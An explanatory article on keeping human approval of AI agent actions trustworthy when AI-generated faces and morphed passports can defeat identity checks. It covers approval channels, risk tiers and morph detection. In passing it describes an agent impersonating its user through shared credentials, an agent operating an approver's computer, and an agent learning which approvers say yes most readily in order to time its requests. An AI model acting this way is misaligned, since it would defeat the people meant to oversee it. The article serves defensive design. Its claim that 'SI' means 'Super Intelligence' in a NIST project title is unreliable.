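# Keeping human approval of AI actions trustworthy when generated faces and voices can defeat identity checks

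## How a human approval channel works and where identity enters

Human approval is a safeguard for AI systems that act on their own. The system may prepare a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, but a particular person must agree before it goes ahead. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as payment software, a code repository or an email account. An approver is a person with authority to allow or refuse the agent's actions. The approval channel is the whole path that carries a request to the approver and the decision back to the system that enforces it. The safeguard works only if the person who responds is who the organisation thinks they are, which has become harder to ensure now that software can generate convincing faces, voices and identity documents.

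Suppose a company has an agent that can release large payments to suppliers and change production software, the software its customers are currently using. The company has enrolled 20 employees as approvers. Some work at head office, while others joined remotely and have never met a colleague in person. For now, any one of the 20 can approve any request.

The company is imaginary, but its channel resembles what cloud providers recommend. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts an agent's actions by risk. Reading data needs no approval, and a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, such as several reviewers or a separate channel. AWS considers it a mistake to send every action to a human, because tired reviewers start to approve without looking.

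### One payment, link by link

Suppose the agent wants to pay a supplier $2 million and the request goes to a finance manager, one of the 20. The first link in the chain dates from months earlier, when she applied to become an approver and the company asked for identity evidence, perhaps a passport or a driving licence. Establishing who she is from that evidence is identity proofing. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote mainly for federal agencies, divide proofing into three steps:

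1. Resolution singles out one unique person among everyone the service deals with.
2. Validation checks that the document is genuine and that details such as the name and date of birth agree with the issuer's records or another reliable source.
3. Verification checks that the applicant is the document's rightful owner, often by comparing a face with a photograph.

Any of these steps can fail. NIST allows automated document checkers to accept up to one in ten of the fraudulent documents they process, so designers should plan for a forged licence getting past the scanner.

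The company then enrols the finance manager by opening an account in her name, recording her as an approver and attaching a means of logging in or signing. It should also send a notice to an address or phone number it has validated, explaining how to dispute the enrolment. If an impostor has used a real person's identity, that person may see the notice and complain. The notice doesn't help if the identity is invented, because there is no real person to complain.

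In this company, approvals are signed with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays inside a phone or a small hardware token, and the company uses the matching public key to check that a signature came from that private key. Anyone who can operate the device can therefore sign, and that may include software. NIST's list of threats includes malicious code on a computer using a connected authenticator (the token or other means of logging in) without the owner's consent. Trusted devices, which are outside the agent's control, are one defense against this.

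The $2 million request now arrives. Software classifies it as high-risk, pauses the agent and sends the request to an approval app. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final classification, because hostile text in the material behind a request could lead a language model to rate it as harmless. The app then shows the finance manager a prompt. It should contain the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences, because the action alone gives the reviewer little basis for a decision.

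The reviewer presses "approve". In one common AWS design, her decision goes to the paused workflow, not directly to the payment system. The workflow has issued a token that identifies the waiting request, and the app returns this token on her behalf with a message of success or failure. Once she has approved, the payment goes out. If nobody had answered in time, the system would normally have blocked it. A log records the reviewer's identity, the times, the operation and the decision.

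The payment system has no direct contact with the finance manager. It relies on a message from an app, which relies on a login or a key. The key identifies her only because the company once linked it to her account after checking a document and a face. AWS's practice describes in some detail how to record a reviewer's identity, but someone has to establish that identity separately beforehand.

### Proofing and authentication

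Authentication means checking, at some later time, that the person present is the one the company enrolled. According to NIST, a successful authentication demonstrates that a person possesses and controls an authenticator belonging to the account, which is narrower than confirming who that person is. Proofing checks whether the company opened the account for the right person, and later logins don't repeat that check.

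NIST assesses the harm from proofing errors and authentication errors separately. A proofing error lets an impostor obtain a credential in someone else's name, while an authentication error lets an intruder into someone else's account, for example with a stolen token. Organisations choose an assurance level from one to three for each function. Our company could therefore give all 20 approvers the best hardware keys on the market and still have enrolled them on weak evidence of their identity. Only the highest proofing level requires the applicant to attend on site and deal with a trained agent.

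Suppose an impostor enrols as the finance manager, using her documents and a fake video of her face. He registers his own phone, which creates a valid key. Months later he receives an accurate prompt about the $2 million payment and approves it. The signature is valid, the app relays the decision correctly, the payment system carries out the instruction, and the log shows the finance manager's name. An auditor who tests each link after enrolment separately will find that they all work. Strong hardware even helps the impostor a little, because a key that nobody can copy or phish keeps everyone else out of the account, including the real finance manager.

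If a thief takes the finance manager's token, she may well notice, and the company can cancel it and give her another. Replacing the token doesn't help if the proofing was wrong, because the new one goes to the impostor. Since any one of the 20 can release a payment, a single bad enrolment is enough to let an impostor release one.

Enrolment can also go wrong without impersonation. The approver may be a fictitious person assembled from real and made-up details, which resolution and validation ought to catch. Two people may share one identity, for instance because the passport photograph is a morph, a blend of two faces that both of them can match. Or one person may enrol twice under different names, so that a company with 20 listed approvers has only 19. Comparing each new face with those already enrolled can find the duplicate, but NIST forbids refusing an applicant on that result alone.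 A human must first rule out a false match, such as one between twins.

### How face comparison works

Much of proofing consists of checking whether two pictures show the same person. A computer can check a password by looking for an exact match, but it can't compare faces this way. The ICO's *How do we process biometric data fairly?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, points out that two captures of the same face are never identical, because the light changes, there is glare on the lens, or people age between enrolment and the next picture.

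The software therefore estimates how alike two images are. It reduces each image to a set of features, often a string of numbers, and compares the two sets to calculate a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it. The outcome is a judgement of probability and always carries some chance of error, so the ICO's *Biometric recognition* warns against treating it as fact.

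The system can make two kinds of error, a false match and a false non-match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

A made-up example shows how the threshold connects them. Five genuine approvers have their faces compared with their own passports and score 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.63, the last because of a poor webcam. Five impostors, each holding another person's passport, score 0.70, 0.52, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.20.

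| Threshold | Genuine approvers rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.72 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.90 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No threshold gets all ten right, because the best impostor (0.70) scored higher than the worst genuine approver (0.63). A threshold high enough to reject the impostor also rejects a real employee. NIST (2019) notes in a study of face recognition that a very high threshold brings the false match rate to zero and the false non-match rate to one, which means the system lets nobody in. To reduce both errors at once, the company would need better pictures or a better algorithm, so that the two groups of scores overlap less.

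Real systems do far better than this. For one-to-one comparisons in proofing, NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and a false non-match rate of 1 in 100 or better. Many products can comfortably beat the false match requirement. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade-press account of NIST's laboratory tests in March 2026, reports on an algorithm that ranked 112th of more than 350 in its best category. With the threshold set for one false match in a million, it rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs. At that rate, checking all 20 of the company's approvers would produce, on average, about one wrongful rejection every five rounds.

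The "1 in 10,000" figure comes from comparisons between people who were not trying to pass for each other, so it does not measure a fraudster's chance of success. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary from the same testing programme, traces false matches mainly to similar faces and finds that they occur even in pristine photographs, while false non-matches depend heavily on image quality. A fraudster can make a false match more likely by impersonating someone they resemble or by sending someone who looks like the target. For much the same reason, NIST's guidelines have human examiners train on relatives, twins and lookalikes. The false match rate applies even less to an image made to resemble the finance manager.

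The rates also vary between demographic groups, even at the same threshold. NIST requires that results for any group be no more than 25% worse than for the population overall. If the overall false match rate is 1 in 10,000, no group's rate may exceed 1.25 in 10,000.

### What generative models changed

Each convincing fake once took skill and time to make. Generative models can now produce faces, voices and pictures of documents cheaply and in quantity, so a fraudster who fails can try again with a new set. NIST describes "increasingly effective and available" AI tools that create or alter images and video of applicants and their documents. Attackers often combine these tools with injection attacks, which feed the false material into the verification system in place of what the camera sees. The targets include document scanners, face comparison and the human examiner on a video call, and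 NIST considers every form of remote proofing vulnerable in some way. The 2025 revision of its guidelines, the first major one since 2017, also introduced requirements against automated attacks on enrolment. It is harder to say how much cheaper or more frequent the fakes have become, and NIST describes the threat only qualitatively.

A generative model can draw a flawless passport page, but it cannot produce the digital signature on the passport's chip without the issuing state's private key. Checking that signature confirms that the state stored the data and that nobody has tampered with it since, according to *A-System Requirements* from ICAO, the UN aviation agency that sets passport standards. The check does not show that the person holding the passport is its owner, and some chips lack the additional protection against copying. A model also cannot press a physical button by itself. *I-HITL*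 (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study of approval channels in which the agent may control the approver's computer, assumes that the agent cannot physically touch a device. It acknowledges that a determined human could rig up sensors or actuators to press the button. A cloned voice on the telephone might also persuade an honest approver to press it.

Generated faces do most of their damage when a company relies on a face to decide who someone is. Everyday approvals do not have to rely on one. NIST allows a face or fingerprint for logging in only in combination with a physical authenticator, because faces and fingerprints are not secret. Someone with a perfect imitation of the finance manager's face would still need her token. At enrolment, the person has no token yet, so the company has to rely on their face and documents.

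## Deciding what each approval must prove

How carefully the company should check faces and documents at enrolment depends on what it will later want an approval to prove. It might want proof that a human made the decision, that a named person made it, that this person had the authority to make it, or, where it requires two approvals, that they came from two different people. Few actions need all four. A company that requires them for every action will end up making people travel for identity checks even if they only approve minor changes, such as spelling corrections.

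### The four guarantees

Suppose the agent wants to correct a spelling mistake on the company's help page. The company would like a person to see the new wording before customers do, and any of its 20 approvers can review it, so the approval only has to prove that a human decided. The agent needs no approval to read a supplier's invoice, because reading changes nothing.

Proving that a human made a decision is hard because employees often let agents use their accounts. In NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, two of the agency's identity specialists warn that an agent running under a local user account can impersonate the user. They recommend giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to whoever operates it. According to Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while the rest run them on shared keys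 or on credentials inherited from humans. If agents have separate credentials, the approval app can refuse any approval that comes from an agent's account, but this doesn't help if the agent has also obtained the finance manager's credential.

The log entry for a new version of the production software needs to name the approver. If the release takes the company's service down, someone will want to ask the engineer who approved it what she checked. If the company discovers that an approver has been taking bribes, it has to be able to find everything else he approved. Nobody is likely to investigate the spelling correction, so its log entry doesn't need a name.

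The $2 million payment also needs proof of authority. An engineer may be who he says he is and still not be allowed to approve it. If the finance manager moves to marketing, her face, passport and key all still match, and only the staff records show that she should no longer approve payments. But any of the 20, whatever their job, should be able to pause a payment that looks wrong, since a mistaken pause usually causes no more than a delay.

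A company can write the limits of someone's authority into the approval itself. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, includes a case study of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong firm whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues an authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything beyond those limits. This defends well against an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it still depends on the firm having given the director's credentials to the real director.

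Changing a supplier's bank account on file needs approval from two people. The change itself moves no money, but every later payment goes to the new account, so one dishonest or deceived approver could redirect them all. One approver is enough for a software release that engineers can undo within minutes.

Meeting one of these guarantees does not necessarily meet the others. A credential could show that its holder may approve payments of up to $5 million but not reveal the holder's name. Two approvals can come from different people even if nobody can name them. Recording two names in the log doesn't prove that two people approved, since both names can belong to one person.

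### How enrolment can go wrong

Bad enrolments fall into a few categories, which do different damage. The table assumes that the rest of the channel works correctly.

| Failure | A human decided | The named human decided | That human had authority | Two approvals came from two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | May break: software could be running the account | Breaks: the name belongs to nobody | Breaks: the company authorised someone who doesn't exist | May break: whoever runs the account may hold another |
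| Impersonated real person | Usually holds | Breaks | Breaks: the authority belonged to the real person | May break: the impostor may hold another account |
| One identity shared by two people | Usually holds | Breaks: the log can't show which of them acted | May break: the company authorised only one of them | May break: either may also have an account of their own |
| One person holding two identities | Usually holds | Breaks for any false name | May break: one person collects powers meant for two | Breaks |
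| Credential lent or sold | May break: the new holder could be using software | Breaks | Breaks, unless the new holder has the same authority | May break: the new holder may be the other approver |

All five failures make the names in the log unreliable. They do less to weaken proof that a human made the decision, because an impostor is still a human. The company can therefore use fairly light identity checks for people who only approve help-page corrections, provided it has some other reason to believe that a person is approving them.

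A two-person requirement also helps in many cases where someone has enrolled under a false identity. An impostor who has enrolled as the finance manager, and holds no other account, still needs a second approver to agree to the payment, and that approver may be honest and notice that something is wrong. The requirement gives no protection when one person controls both accounts.

Lending a credential differs from the other failures because the original enrolment was sound. Suppose the finance manager goes on holiday and leaves her token and PIN with her deputy, who uses them to approve payments. She would pass a repeat identity check when she returns, and the deputy may have had the authority to approve those payments. But the log now contains false entries, and if the deputy was also the second approver on one of the payments, one person approved it twice.

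### What current rules and guidance ask for

Current rules and guidance give some detail on when a human should be involved, but much less on how to establish who that human is.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's main provision on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively, including by overriding the output and stopping the system. The phrase "natural persons" rules out assigning this oversight to other software. The article does not require a human to approve each action in advance or anyone to verify the overseers' identities.

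A separate provision, the European Commission's *Article 26*, covers authority. It requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article describes an identity check or sets a standard for its reliability, though Article 26 arguably implies one, since a company that has enrolled an impostor has not assigned oversight to the person it trained. For remote biometric identification, however, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and the European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system's logs to identify those people.

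These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. A July amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Our company may never have to comply, because the stand-alone category covers specified uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and an agent that pays suppliers would probably fall outside it. The agent could be covered if it also screened job applicants.

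NIST has so far mostly asked questions about how to link agents to the people who authorise them. In a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project for the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that the human can authorise its actions, and how to trace those actions back to the authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny. Most of their questions concern the agent's identity rather than the human's. The paper sets no requirements. It lists NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which have three levels of proofing, among the documents the project would apply, but does not choose a level for approvers.

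Otsuka and colleagues rate the paper "Directional", their term for work that is sound in concept but offers no guidance on implementation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in much of the text), summarizes the comments and invites more. The project has not yet set requirements for approving agent actions, so any claim made to the company that a product meets NIST's requirements for them is premature.

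Guidance that sorts actions by risk is more practical. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. High-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, have to wait for human approval.

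The six agencies say each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and prove it again before every privileged call. For humans, they recommend strong authentication in general terms and want authorised commands to be cryptographically signed, but they do not mention identity proofing for approvers. An impostor with a properly issued key could meet all of these requirements for humans. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so by their standard our company should not have given its agent access to $2 million payments.

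IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, including payments and outgoing messages, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database it has no reason to use. For high-risk actions, the approver may also have to write a justification. The framework's advice on human oversight covers the approver's training and expertise, but not verification of the approver's identity. AWS wants that identity logged, but doesn't ask for identity proofing either.

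The company will therefore have to set its own standard. NIST's three proofing levels are a reasonable place to start.

### Naming approvers or keeping them pseudonymous

Since only one of the guarantees involves a name, the company could enrol its approvers under pseudonyms. The log would show that approver 7 released the payment, and a sealed register, perhaps held by the company's lawyers, would link approver 7 to the finance manager.

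The main argument for names is accountability. The NIST specialists say a core principle of access management is verifying the identity and permissions of whoever is completing a transaction. They single out financial transactions as needing non-repudiation, meaning that people can't credibly deny what they did. Names also make revocation faster. When the finance manager resigns, an administrator can find her key and cancel it the same day, without asking anyone to open a register. Names can also expose conflicts of interest. If approver 7 is married to the supplier's owner, her colleagues may notice the problem in a log that names her, but not in one that lists only a number.

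The best argument for pseudonyms is that they protect approvers from coercion. Criminals have reason to bribe or threaten anyone who can release $2 million, and they could use a leaked list of approvers to find targets. If the agent can see who approved what, it might learn which approvers say yes most readily and time its requests to reach them. A junior employee may also find it easier to refuse a payment that the chief executive wants if the chief executive can't see who refused.

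Approval records also affect the approver's privacy. IMDA suggests tracking how often humans override the agent and how long they take to respond, and looking for people whose decisions differ markedly from the norm. Over a year, these measurements form a detailed record of someone's performance at work. A stable pseudonym is enough for this analysis, because the auditor only needs to know which decisions came from the same person.

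I expect identifying approvers by name to be the better choice for our company, because it already knows who its employees are and must be able to remove them.

Pseudonyms would also do little to hide identities in a group of 20, where colleagues could soon work out who approver 7 is from her hours and the requests she handles. Much of the protection against coercion comes from hiding names from outsiders and the agent, which the company can do while keeping a named log for a few auditors. Pseudonyms make more sense when the approvers come from outside the organisation, or when the people most likely to pressure them can read the log. Personhood credentials, which prove that someone is a real person without revealing who, could extend that approach.

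### Sorting five actions into tiers

The company can now replace its rule that any one of the 20 may approve anything. Suppose that nine of the approvers are engineers, six work in finance and five have other jobs. One reasonable scheme, using the six agencies' criteria of impact, likelihood and reversibility, looks like this:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Who approves | What the approval must prove |
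|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and draft a payment | No money has moved | Nobody | Nothing |
| Correct a spelling mistake on the help page | Slight embarrassment, undone in minutes | Any of the 20 | A human decided |
| Release a new version of the production software | The service may fail until engineers restore the old version | One of the nine engineers | A named human decided, with authority |
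| Change the bank account on file for a supplier | Later payments go to the wrong account, perhaps for weeks | Two of the six finance staff | All four guarantees |
| Pay a supplier $2 million | The company may never recover the money | Two of the six finance staff | All four guarantees |

The tiers also show where to spend money on proofing. The six finance staff should meet NIST's highest level, which requires an in-person visit. The middle level may be enough for the engineers, and the other five could use their ordinary company accounts. The company then brings in six people instead of 20. If an engineer later moves to finance, she needs the stronger check before approving her first payment.

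Help-page corrections are the only changes in the table that the company might reasonably approve in bulk. AWS describes persistent trust grants, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and later operations that match it go ahead without review. It advises tying each grant to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and either excluding higher-risk operations or having reviewers reconfirm them regularly. Under such a grant, the log proves that a human approved the pattern, but not that a human looked at each correction.

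A fixed table can miss risks that depend on the circumstances. If large payments need two approvers and small ones need only one, a series of small payments to the same supplier could add up to $2 million without a second approver. The company should apply its limit to the total over a period as well as to each payment. AWS suggests combining the type of action with signals such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies, which could move a request up a tier.

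The software tier needs an exception too. A release that alters the payment system or the approval app could allow payments without finance approval, so it belongs in the same tier as the $2 million payment. Any change to the list of approvers belongs there too, because anyone who can add a name can supply the second approval for everything else.

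## Checking the approver's photo and passport for morphing

Each of the six finance staff will bring a passport to the office to enrol as an approver. An examiner can handle the document, read its chip and compare the photograph with the staff member's face. The passport can pass all of these checks even if the photograph is a morph that blends the staff member's face with another person's, which could let that person use the passport too.

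### How one genuine passport can serve two people

Many countries let people supply their own photograph when they apply for a passport. *Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019) describes how fraudsters exploit this. Someone with a clean record applies in his own name but submits a photograph that blends his face with that of an accomplice whose criminal record prevents him from travelling. The passport officer compares the submitted photograph with earlier ones of the applicant, finds them similar enough and issues the passport. The accomplice then travels on it, because he also looks enough like the photograph.

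Investigators call a passport issued with a morphed photo a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. Its paper, inks and watermarks are authentic, so an examiner checking them for forgery will find none. The chip's signature is also valid, because the issuing state stored and signed the morph, but it doesn't show whether the photo resembles more than one person.

Meeting the applicant in person doesn't fix this, because the passport photograph is the same as it would be over a webcam. The named person and the passport are both real, so resolution and validation succeed. Only verification fails, because the examiner compares the applicant's face with a photograph that two people can match.

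Suppose a woman with a clean record holds a passport whose photo blends her face with that of an accomplice convicted of fraud. The accomplice could attend the enrolment with that passport. The company would run its background check on the name in the passport, find nothing, and give payment authority to someone it would otherwise have rejected. It would also send its notice of enrolment to the named woman, who is part of the scheme and won't complain.

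Alternatively, the named woman could enrol and do the job for a year. The accomplice could then arrive with the passport, claim to have lost her token and ask for a new one. If the company checked her face only against the passport, she might well get it. Two people could then approve payments under one name, and if the accomplice had an account of her own, they could defeat a rule that requires two approvers.

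### The known cases

NIST's guidance on dealing with morphs, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), traces the academic literature back to "The Magic Passport", a 2014 conference paper by Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni. In September 2018 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that activists from the Peng Collective had got a photomontage into a real passport.

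Criminals were using morphed passports by 2020, when the authorities caught several passengers from a single flight carrying them. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* cites an account of the case that an official from Slovenia's interior ministry gave at a 2022 conference. The travellers had passed through automated passport gates, and an alert Polish border guard caught one of them. They wanted to claim refugee status in Canada and had paid between €15,000 and €30,000 each. Science Norway, a research news site, reports that Albanian travellers bought Slovenian passports with photos that blended their faces with those of the Slovenian holders. By its count, border inspectors around Europe have found more than 1,000 morphed passports.

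These cases all involve people travelling rather than enrolling as approvers at a company. But a fraudster hoping to release a $2 million payment could easily afford what the travellers paid.

Nobody knows how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother call their prevalence "unknown and difficult to quantify" without technical means of detection, and note that traditional border and immigration work exposed the known cases. At a 2025 workshop, the biometrics researcher Christoph Busch said the question was impossible to answer, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. The same article reports that, of 112 respondents to a survey at a conference organised by NIST, ten had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024 and another six had seen at least 50. Attendees probably see more morphs than most passport officers do, and some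 of them may have counted the same cases.

When iMARS, an EU research project, surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries, detected morphing cases still seemed few, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. Morphs may be rare, or officers may rarely notice them, and the experiments on human detection make the second explanation plausible.

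### How well people spot morphs

In May 2026 the psychologist David Robertson told a workshop that untrained observers shown equal blends of two faces had accepted just over two-thirds of them as matches. Making people aware of morphs had improved the result by only 10 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

The two-thirds figure almost certainly comes from an experiment in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017). Twenty-eight people at the University of York played passport officers. Each saw 49 pairs of pictures, a traveller's face beside a photograph in a passport frame, and decided whether the two matched. They weren't told that some of the photographs were morphs. They accepted 68% of the 50/50 morphs, compared with 8% of the photographs that showed someone else. Each person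 judged only seven 50/50 morphs, so the figure is based on 196 decisions.

The small benefit from training is harder to reconcile with that paper. In a second experiment, Robertson and colleagues warned 42 other people about morphs, showed them an example, told them which flaws to look for and let them answer "morph". This group accepted only 21% of the even blends. Individuals correctly labelled between 14% and 100% of them.

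*Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018) also reports that instruction helped. Eighty people recruited at a public event tried to pick out the manipulated pictures from sets of ten, with no genuine photograph for comparison. At first, they found 48% of the morphs. After brief guidance, one group found 71%. The other group, which also practised on 20 pairs with feedback, found 79%.

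These gains seem to depend on the quality of the pictures. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that the morphs in both studies had visible flaws, which the guidance had told people to look for. They repeated the 2018 experiment with more realistic morphs and a new set of tips, again with 80 participants, and found no improvement. In the practice round, people asked to pick the morph from two pictures were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. A company should plan around this result, since anyone who goes to the trouble of obtaining a morphed passport will presumably use a good picture.

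Kramer and colleagues also tested people face to face, which is closer to what happens at an enrolment desk. Students approached 1,410 strangers on a university campus, showed each one a small photograph and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" The strangers, who had unlimited time to answer, accepted 83% of the true photographs, 49% of the morphs and 16% of the photographs of someone else. Of the 470 people who saw a morph, only 15 mentioned anything like computer manipulation when asked whether they had a reason to reject the picture.

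The strangers then read a sheet of tips and judged whether the picture was a morph. They identified 64% of the morphs, but also suspected 36% of the genuine photographs. An examiner with that record would wrongly suspect about seven of the company's 20 approvers.

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) found in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* that professionals do only slightly better. Their participants came from more than 40 countries and included border guards, passport caseworkers and document examiners. When 469 of them compared a suspect photo with a trusted one taken at a border gate, they averaged 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The average fell to 59% when 410 of them judged a single photo on its own. A group of 103 students scored 57% on the two-photo test.

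The length of someone's training in face comparison made no significant difference on that version. Specialists who compare faces for a living did better, averaging 73%, and 12 of the 44 scored above 90%. Robertson similarly proposes that borders choose people with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces instead of trying to train everyone. That may help, but in his own 2017 paper some participants who matched ordinary photographs perfectly were very poor at spotting morphs. The company would have to test candidates on morphs specifically, and it is unlikely to have such a person on its staff. The Norwegian ID Centre has developed a training course on morphs, but offers it only to government bodies.

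### What detection software compares

The company's face comparison software may not catch morphs that its examiner misses. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* covers a May 2026 presentation by Mei Ngan of NIST. Over the previous seven years, leading developers had greatly reduced how often their algorithms failed to recognise people, but the same algorithms had become little or no better at resisting morphs. This makes sense because the software measures resemblance, and a morph resembles both people whose faces it combines. Raising the match threshold would reject more morphs, but also more genuine employees.

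ISO/IEC 20059, an international standard published in 2025, sets out how to measure this weakness. Its main measure, morphing attack potential, counts how many pictures of the contributing people will match a morph, and on how many face recognition systems. Morphs that match more pictures on more systems pose a greater threat. The company could ask its supplier for results under the standard. These results would show how readily the matching software accepts morphs, but not whether a separate detector can catch them.

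Morphing detectors come in two kinds. A single-image detector searches the suspect photo alone for traces that common morphing methods leave. A differential detector compares the suspect photo with one known to be genuine, such as one taken by a border gate, and checks whether the two are consistent with a single person.

Single-image detectors learn from examples and struggle with morphs unlike those they were trained on. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that these detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag one genuine photograph in 100. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs in a collection that the same university had produced with its own methods.

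The best detectors have improved since then, but the pattern remains. In August 2025 NIST reported that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs from software they had trained on, again with one false alarm per 100 genuine photographs, but their accuracy could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors caught 72% to 90% of morphs across all the methods tested. Ngan and Grother explain that differential detectors usually build on face recognition, so they rely more on who is in the two pictures than on traces left by a particular program. A new morphing program may leave different traces, but its morphs still have to combine two people's faces.

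This favours the differential kind for our company, which doesn't know what software a fraudster might have used and can easily take a genuine photograph of anyone who comes to the office.

Some researchers are trying to reconstruct the accomplice's face from the passport photograph and a live picture of the person presenting it. This technique is called demorphing, and NIST has added a test of it. If it becomes reliable, an investigator could find out who else can use the passport, and the company could check whether that person also works there.

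Any detection rate depends on the quality of the morphs in the test. The newest figure, from Ngan's talk in May 2026, is that one of the leading differential detectors would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in 100. Biometric Update's account of the talk doesn't specify the quality of those morphs. For low-quality morphs, the best algorithms in 2025 were approaching error rates of 2% for both missed morphs and false alarms, which experts consider good enough for operational use. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the results page for the agency's continuing tests, groups morphs by quality and compares detectors at a stricter setting of three false alarms per 1,000 genuine photographs. A vendor's claim to catch 95% of morphs is of little use without the false alarm rate and the quality of the morphs.

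### Why a small company can investigate every alarm

Suppose a detector has an error rate of 2% in both directions, so that it misses 2% of morphs and wrongly flags 2% of genuine photographs. A passport office uses it on 10,000 applications, five of which contain morphs. Our company uses it on its 20 approvers, one of whom has a morphed passport. Both numbers of morphs are invented. On average, the results would be:

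| | Passport office | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs checked | 10,000 | 20 |
| Morphs among them | 5 | 1 |
| Morphs flagged | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| Genuine photographs flagged | 199.9 | 0.38 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 2% | about 70% |

The detector is equally accurate in both places. At the passport office, genuine photographs outnumber morphs by about 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces about 40 false alarms for every correct one. Officers who see that many false alarms may stop taking any alarm seriously. At the company, an alarm is more likely than not to be correct.

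The 70% figure assumes that one approver in 20 has a morphed passport, which is a hundred times the rate at the passport office. If morphs were equally rare in both places, only about 2% of the company's alarms would be real, as at the passport office. But the company would still get very few alarms. If all 20 passports were genuine, the detector would raise 0.4 false alarms on average, with about a one-in-three chance of raising any. The company can therefore investigate every alarm, however many of the passports are morphed.

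The company can also use a more sensitive setting. Ngan and Grother advise organisations to set the threshold according to their risk and their capacity to investigate. A passport agency might accept more missed morphs to keep its caseload manageable. In the 2020 tests, one differential detector missed at most 16% of the morphs in each of the six collections when it was allowed to flag one genuine photograph in ten. At that setting, the passport office would get about 1,000 false alarms and the company about two. At the less sensitive setting in Ngan's 2026 example, the company would have a 28% chance of missing its one morph.

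An alarm should prompt another photograph before anyone is accused. For alarms from a differential detector, Ngan and Grother recommend taking a new, high-quality live picture and repeating the comparison. The examiner should also look for lasting features, such as scars, moles or ear shape, that differ between the two pictures. A face comparison score that is unusually low for two pictures of the same person adds to the suspicion. None of these signs is conclusive, because ageing, injury, surgery or a poor photograph can also cause them.

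The company could also ask for a second document with a different photograph, such as a driving licence. If the doubt remains, the company can let the employee approve help-page corrections but not payments until someone resolves it.

### Keeping morphs out of the channel

Ngan and Grother consider keeping morphs out one of the most effective defences. Their first choice is attended live capture, in which a trusted staff member is present when the photograph is taken, so the applicant has no chance to submit an altered one. To save people long journeys, an agency can authorise photographers in places such as town halls and post offices, provided it trains and vets them and they send the pictures directly to the agency.

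If nobody can attend, the next choice is another form of trusted capture, such as a secure photo booth or a phone app that sends the picture straight to the agency. Ngan and Grother trust these less, because someone could hold a false image up to the camera or feed one into the software. The same risk is the main difficulty with approvers who enrol remotely. Detection is the last choice, for agencies that have to accept photographs from applicants. They can combine both kinds of detector with a comparison against the applicant's earlier passport photographs and a search for the same face under other names.

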